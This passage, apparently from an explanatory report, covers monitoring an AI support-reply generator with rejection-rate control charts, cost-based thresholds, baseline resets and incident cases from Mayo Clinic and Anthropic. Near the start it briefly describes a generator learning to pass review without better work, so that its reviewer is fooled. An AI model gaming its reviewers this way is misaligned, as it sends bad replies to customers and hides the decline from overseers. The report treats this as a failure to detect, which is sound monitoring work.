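| Laxer reviewer | Down | Down | Fewer rejections | No difference | Same defect rate, more bad drafts among those accepted |
| Learned passing | Down | Down | Same | Current version looks better to the usual reviewer | Defect rate no lower, more bad drafts among those accepted |

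A generator decline, a base-rate shift and a stricter reviewer can each raise the rejection rate for every type of request. The anchors show whether the reviewer has become stricter. The rerun then separates a generator decline from a base-rate shift, because both versions get the same share of questions that the documents can't answer. The "true classes" in the table are fraudulent and honest transactions for the bank's fraud model, and questions with and without an answer in the documents for the support team.

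The rejection rate can fall because the reviewer has become laxer, because the model has learned to pass review without producing better work, or because its work has improved. The anchors again show whether the reviewer has become laxer, but only the audit can distinguish the other two causes. The rerun can mislead here because the usual reviewer prefers the new drafts in both cases, so an independent auditor should also judge some of the rerun drafts.

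Real alarms often have more than one cause, so the team should check that the cause it has found is large enough to explain the whole rise. Suppose the rejection rate has risen from 5% to 7%, and second reviews show that reviewers now reject 2.5% of good drafts instead of 1.875%. That change would raise the rate only to 5.6%, leaving 1.4 points unexplained.

### The Mayo Clinic alert

An investigation may find no technical fault, as with Mayo Clinic's infection-isolation alert, which clinicians began to override more often. Al Wahsh and colleagues examined roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts there, and eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides rose sharply for three of the eleven, including the isolation alert, and were stable for the other eight. The average override rate would not have distinguished the two groups, since it was 95.3% for the three and 95.0% for the eight.

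A panel of more than thirty experts looked at the trends but was unfamiliar with the isolation alert, so the researchers set up two smaller groups to investigate it.

The technical group checked what triggered the alert, how often it fired and who received it, and found no errors or recent changes. The other group included operational managers and clinical staff from the site with the most overrides. It found two likely causes besides the end of universal masking and the site's many new nurses. The clinic had designed the alert for infection-control administrators but later changed it to interrupt nurses and other clinicians, and patients at this site had unusually complex needs.

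The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. They note that the clinic's dashboards could show that the trend was changing but not why. Their explanation rests on timing and interviews, but searching the software's change log alone would have found nothing. The support team's timeline should therefore include price changes, new policies and new reviewers as well as software releases.

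### Graded responses

The team can act before it finds the cause. Google advises its engineers to limit the harm from a major outage first, while saving logs and other evidence for the investigation. The response should depend on how serious the problem looks and how strong the evidence is.

Faust and colleagues use four colour-coded stages to tell clinical staff about the state of their model. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change, such as a new screen layout. Yellow means performance may have suffered, for example because scores are a day old, and staff should use their discretion. Red means staff should not use the model until somebody has fixed it.

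The support team could use three responses:

- **More review.** The team reads 800 random drafts a day instead of 400. This catches more bad drafts and shows sooner whether the rise is real.
- **Narrower use.** If the breakdown shows that only technical drafts have got worse, people answer technical questions and the generator continues with billing.
- **Rollback.** The team returns to the previous version of the model, prompt or tools.

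Reviewing more outputs is a suitable response to almost any alarm. Restricting what the AI is used for makes sense once the breakdown points to one type of request. Rolling back immediately is worthwhile if the rise is very large or the drafts reveal private data, provided a recent change is a plausible cause. Otherwise, rollback can wait for the rerun. It won't help if the rise comes from a stricter reviewer or a change in the requests, and it can undo real improvements.

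Engineers often reverse a change before they fully understand the fault. Chen and colleagues found that rollbacks resolved 15.2% of the Microsoft incidents and code fixes only 7.6%, although code bugs had caused 21.5%. A rollback can also test the explanation, but a fall in the rejection rate afterwards is weak evidence, because alarms tend to follow days when the rate was high by chance, and it would often fall anyway. A better test is to roll back the change for a random half of requests and compare the two halves over the same days.

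### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what the team does when the alarm sounds. *RESCUE* (2026) shows this for monitors that stop a robot and restart its task when they predict a failure. In one test, the monitor detected 88% of failures. But restarting runs that would have succeeded wasted so much time that the monitor would have been worth using only with a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less. The designers had aimed for 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

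Acheson Duncan published the first cost model for control charts in 1956. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set out a later version by Lorenzen and Vance, which includes the costs of sampling, false alarms, repairs and poor output. For choosing a threshold, a simpler formula is enough:

**cost per decline = W × D/A₀ + C × A₁**

Here W is the cost of a false alarm and C is the daily cost of an undetected decline. D is the average number of days between real declines, A₀ is the average number between false alarms, and A₁ is the average number before the chart detects a decline.

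Suppose the generator writes 4,000 drafts a day, and 3,600 of them go to customers without review. If the rejection rate rises to 7% because the generator has got worse, the defect rate has risen from 4% to about 6.6%, and about 94 more bad replies reach customers each day. If each bad reply costs the company $10, C is $940. Suppose that investigating a false alarm costs $1,000 and that real declines occur every 180 days.

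| Chart | False alarm every | Delay | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total per decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 175 days | 3.1 days | $1,030 | $2,910 | $3,940 |
| CUSUM, threshold 12.8 | 480 days | 3.8 days | $380 | $3,570 | $3,950 |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 1,070 days | 4.3 days | $170 | $4,040 | $4,210 |
| p-chart | 480 days | 7 days | $380 | $6,580 | $6,960 |

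The choice of chart matters much more than the exact threshold. The formula gives almost the same cost for thresholds of 10 and 12.8, but about half of the alarms would be false at 10 and about a quarter at 12.8. The higher threshold is probably better, because people who get many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. Chen and colleagues also point out that false alarms delay work on real incidents, a delay that the formula leaves out.

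If every alarm triggered an automatic rollback, and an unnecessary rollback cost $5,000, the totals for the three CUSUM thresholds would be about $8,060, $5,450 and $4,880. The team would want a threshold of at least 15 in that case. It can also use a lower threshold for extra review and a higher one for rollback.

Eliminating false alarms altogether is usually a mistake. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risk, tested a drift alarm in 48 runs. Doubling the threshold extended the interval between false alarms from 10 monitoring windows to 52. But the alarm detected 38 declines instead of 41, and the average delay rose from 1.46 windows to 2.87. During that delay, the worsened model scored about 3,400 patients instead of 1,800. The averages leave out the declines the alarm missed, so they understate the harm from the higher threshold.

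### When to reset the baseline

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) gives three conditions for recalculating a chart's limits. The data must show a significant change, the team must have identified a real process change that caused it, and the change must have lasted for enough data points.

The guide demonstrates the risks with an imaginary hospital team that records 15 rolls of a die as successful patient outcomes, then adds 20 to each of the next 12 rolls to represent a better treatment. A character called Shifty recalculates the limits after only four of the higher points. The new limits are too narrow, and three later points fall outside them although nothing has changed. Another character, Reluctant, never recalculates. When outcomes later drop to between 14 and 16, they are still far above the original limits, so the chart doesn't reveal the deterioration.

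Even when the team knows the cause of an alarm, it should keep other changes out of the new baseline. If technical questions have permanently grown from 37.5% to 62.5% of requests, the team can calculate the new centre line from the old rejection rates for each type: 0.375 × 2% + 0.625 × 10% = 7%. Averaging recent rejections would also build any decline in the generator into the baseline. If the review guidelines have changed, reviewers can judge a sample of saved baseline drafts under the new ones. If the generator got worse and the team has repaired it, the team should keep the old limits.

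An unexplained alarm never justifies resetting the control limits. iSixSigma, a quality-management website, likewise advises continuing to look for the cause if that is worthwhile, and not recalculating the limits. Suppose the rejection rate has risen to 7%, nobody can find out why, and the team makes 7% the new centre line. The upper limit of the p-chart rises from 8.3% to 10.8%. The alarms stop, but if the generator really has got worse, 94 extra bad replies still reach customers every day. If the rate later rises to 9%, the chance of a signal each day is about 10%, compared with about two-thirds under the old limit.

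If the old limits stay in place, the chart will keep signalling, and people may stop looking at it. The team can add a temporary second chart centred on 7% to detect any further rise. The original chart should stay in use, with the date of the unexplained change marked on it, until somebody finds the cause or the rate returns to normal.

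## How early the warning comes compared with other signals

A decline can be explained only after reviewers have made their decisions, the chart has accumulated enough evidence, and someone has investigated. The table adds up these three delays in days, at 400 reviews a day. It uses the three-day wait for late decisions and the CUSUM designed for a rise to 7%, and it assumes the investigation takes three days.

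| Lasting rise in the rejection rate | Waiting for decisions | Accumulating evidence | Investigating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | about 7 |
| 5% to 7% | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | about 10 |
| 5% to 6% | 3 | 13 | 3 | about 19 |
| 5% to 5.8% | 3 | 21 | 3 | about 27 |

After a rise to 7%, more than 900 extra bad replies would reach customers before the team knew the cause. If reviewers decided on every draft the same day, the first total would fall from 7 days to 4, but the last only from 27 to 24. To detect small rises sooner, the team would need more reviews rather than faster ones. With a CUSUM designed for a rise to 6%, the team would detect the rise to 5.8% in about 15 days with 400 reviews a day and about 5 days with 1,600.

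### When a fault affects only some requests

A serious fault could raise the overall rejection rate from 5% to only 5.8%, because unaffected requests dilute the change. Suppose a fault doubles the rejection rate for 16% of requests. The overall rate is then 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 10% = 5.8%.

A separate chart for the affected requests would detect the fault much sooner. About 448 of them reach reviewers each week, and rejections would rise from about 22 to 45. With limits at three standard deviations, the chart would have about a 90% chance of signalling in the first week. But the team would need to have started charting that group before it knew about the fault.

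If the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, the total rejection rate would rise to 5.04%. Reviewers would see about three affected drafts a day and reject one every three days instead of every six, so even a separate chart for those drafts would take a long time to signal. A company that reviewed 40,000 drafts a day would see 320 affected ones. If it charted them separately, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the fault on the first day.

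### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

The 0.8% and 16% shares come from the first of three infrastructure bugs that made some responses from Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates this bug from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect from August 29. The bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% at its worst. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted.

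Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and started investigating in late August, when reports became more frequent and persistent. The company's evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

Another fault that August was much shorter. According to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025), an upgrade to the company's serving software degraded some responses from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours before the company reversed it. A chart with a three-day wait for decisions would not have plotted even the first affected day by then.

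### Anthropic's product changes in 2026

The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before Anthropic reversed or fixed them. InfoQ (2026) points out that neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product caught any of them.

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The second change introduced the bug that deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle. It passed human code review, automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The third change, an instruction to write less, had passed several weeks of testing.

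Early reports were again hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic says users made it possible to find the faults by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

One user's records come closer to a rejection log. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 session logs by Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD. She found that Claude Code had become 70% less likely to read files before changing code, and that the number of triggers for misbehaviour, which resemble rejections by an automated reviewer, had risen to 173. But Laurenzo dated the decline from February, before the first of the three changes, and the blog Rentier Digital notes that Anthropic disputed some of the interpretations. So the analysis doesn't show how soon a chart of these triggers would have detected the changes.

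### What separate charts might have added

Comparing rejection rates across platforms could have helped engineers locate the 2025 routing bug. Anthropic reported that misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If rejections had risen only among customers using Anthropic's own service, engineers would have had a reason to look there first.

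In 2026, Anthropic knew before releasing one change that it would affect sessions idle for more than an hour, so it could have started a separate chart for those sessions on the day of the release. The support team can do the same whenever it makes a change aimed at particular requests.

Nobody can calculate from the published accounts when such charts would have signalled. Anthropic reported what share of requests the routing bug affected, but not how often users rejected the affected responses or how that rate varied from day to day, so the doubling in the example above is an assumption. If rejections among affected requests had risen only from 5% to 6%, even the right chart would have been slow to signal. It is also easy to choose the right groups in hindsight.

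### Complaints

Complaints gave the first warning in both incidents. For the support team, whether complaints or rejections would signal first depends on how many customers complain. When the rejection rate rises to 7%, the number of bad replies reaching customers goes from about 147 to 241 a day. If one in ten of these customers complains the same day, a CUSUM of complaints with the same false-alarm rate as the rejection chart would signal after two or three days. If only one in fifty complains, it would take about nine days. The rejection chart takes about seven days, including the wait for decisions.

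Complaints can also draw attention to a fault that affects few requests but many people, as the routing bug did, because a person may complain after a single bad response. But a widely shared post can increase complaints without any change in the generator, and people who give up on the service may never complain.

### Fixed tasks

Running the same tasks every day avoids the wait for reviewers and keeps the inputs constant. MarginLab, an independent group, does this with Claude Code, using 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project, which always tests the latest release, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

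In January 2026, MarginLab's page showed a fall in the pass rate from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. If the 58% were exact, the result would land within 3.8 points of it about 95% of the time by chance, so the fall would be just large enough to be statistically significant. But a commenter in a discussion reproduced on frontpage pointed out that the baseline was also an estimate. If it also came from 655 runs, the fall would have to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant.

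In the same discussion, an Anthropic engineer disclosed a fault in Claude Code's *harness*, the software around the model. The company had introduced the fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. At 50 runs a day, it could have affected at most about 150 of the 655 runs. It could explain the whole fall only if it lowered the pass rate in those runs by about 17 points.

A single day's result has a margin of error of about 14 points. The tracker's author acknowledged on Hacker News that this margin was too wide to be very useful, and estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at standard prices. A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark suggested running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. At the same price per run, that would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

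A CUSUM would make better use of the existing runs. Set to give a false alarm about every 480 days, it would detect a lasting four-point fall in about three weeks. That estimate assumes that every task has the same chance of passing, which overstates the noise. If 20 of the tasks always pass, 12 never do and 18 pass half the time, the average is still 58%, but the daily standard deviation is 4.2 points instead of 7. The CUSUM would then detect the same fall in about ten days.

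Fixed tasks can catch a fault before release, when there are no rejections yet. They miss faults the tasks don't exercise, such as the idle-session bug. They also miss faults the grader doesn't check for, such as many of those maintainers found in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

Tasks also become less useful as they leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends switching to SWE-bench Pro for this reason. A team that replaces its tasks should run the old and new sets together for a while, as it would with anchor sets.

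### Input features

A chart of the inputs can signal a change in requests on the day it happens. The support system receives 4,000 requests a day, and 37.5% are technical. If that share rose to 40%, a p-chart of all the requests would have about a 60% chance of signalling on the first day. But the change would raise the rejection rate only from 5% to 5.2%, so most such alarms would not be worth a long investigation.

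Input charts are most useful for noticing a new product or a new kind of question before enough drafts have been reviewed to reveal it. They can't detect a fault in the generator if customers keep asking the same things. None of Anthropic's bugs or product changes began with a change in what users asked, so an input chart would at best have picked up users' reactions to bad responses.

Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools often track changes in inputs and predictions. Only two of their 94 sources cover monitoring for changes in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes, which are closer to what the support team means by drift.

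### Scoring by a model

A model can score far more drafts than people can read, and do it within minutes. Suppose an automated reviewer checks all 4,000 drafts each day, rejecting 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It is less accurate than the human reviewers, and its normal rejection rate is 7.2%. If the generator gets worse enough to raise the human reviewers' rejection rate from 5% to 7%, the automated reviewer's rate rises to 8.6%. A p-chart of the automated decisions has about a 66% chance of signalling on the first day, compared with 14% for a chart of the human decisions, which also take three days to arrive. The advantage shrinks if the automated reviewer's rejection rate ordinarily varies from day to day more than chance would explain.

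The team could save money by scoring a random sample of drafts. But at 400 drafts a day, the less accurate reviewer would take longer than people to detect the decline, not counting the time saved on waiting.

A scoring model first detects the faults that it can identify from the draft and the documents it has. It misses faults that it shares with the generator, and switching to a new version of the scoring model can be enough to trigger an alarm. According to Naveed and colleagues, researchers have done little to test whether such evaluators remain reliable across models and changing conditions, or whether they agree with users and experts.

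### Evidence that monitoring works

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues offers little help in ranking these signals. Of the nine live evaluations it found, industry teams conducted six and academics three. Evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as accuracy and computing delay, and seldom measure the effect on the monitor's users or the business. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 33 are websites for monitoring tools.

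One vendor, Sentry, reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that incident resolution is 20–30% faster. The second figure measures how quickly people fix problems they have already found, not how early the product detects a decline in response quality.

The review recommends deliberately introducing faults and measuring how long a monitor takes to detect them. The support team could do this with little effort by replaying a past failure, such as the broken document search, on a known share of requests in a test system and comparing when each signal responds. Reviewers should judge the resulting drafts at their normal pace, because immediate decisions would leave out part of the delay.

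### Where rejections lead and where they lag

Rejections are most likely to give the first warning when a fault is visible to a careful reader, affects many requests and falls outside the fixed tests. For example, the generator might start applying a new refund policy to old orders. The test set might contain no such orders, the requests would look normal, and a scoring model that wasn't given the policy's start date would accept the drafts. Customers might not complain until their next bill.

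Rejections will usually reveal a fault later than fixed tests that cover it, and they will usually reveal a change in what customers ask about later than input charts. A fault in a small share of requests can also generate complaints long before it changes the total rejection rate. Separate charts for subsets of requests reduce that delay only if they cover the affected requests and include enough reviews.

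When quality declines gradually, which signal gives the first warning depends mainly on volume. A model that scores every draft can reveal the decline days or weeks before human rejections do, if it can detect the fault. If neither the model nor the reviewers can detect it, the first warning has to come from outcomes, such as reopened tickets or refunds that never arrived.
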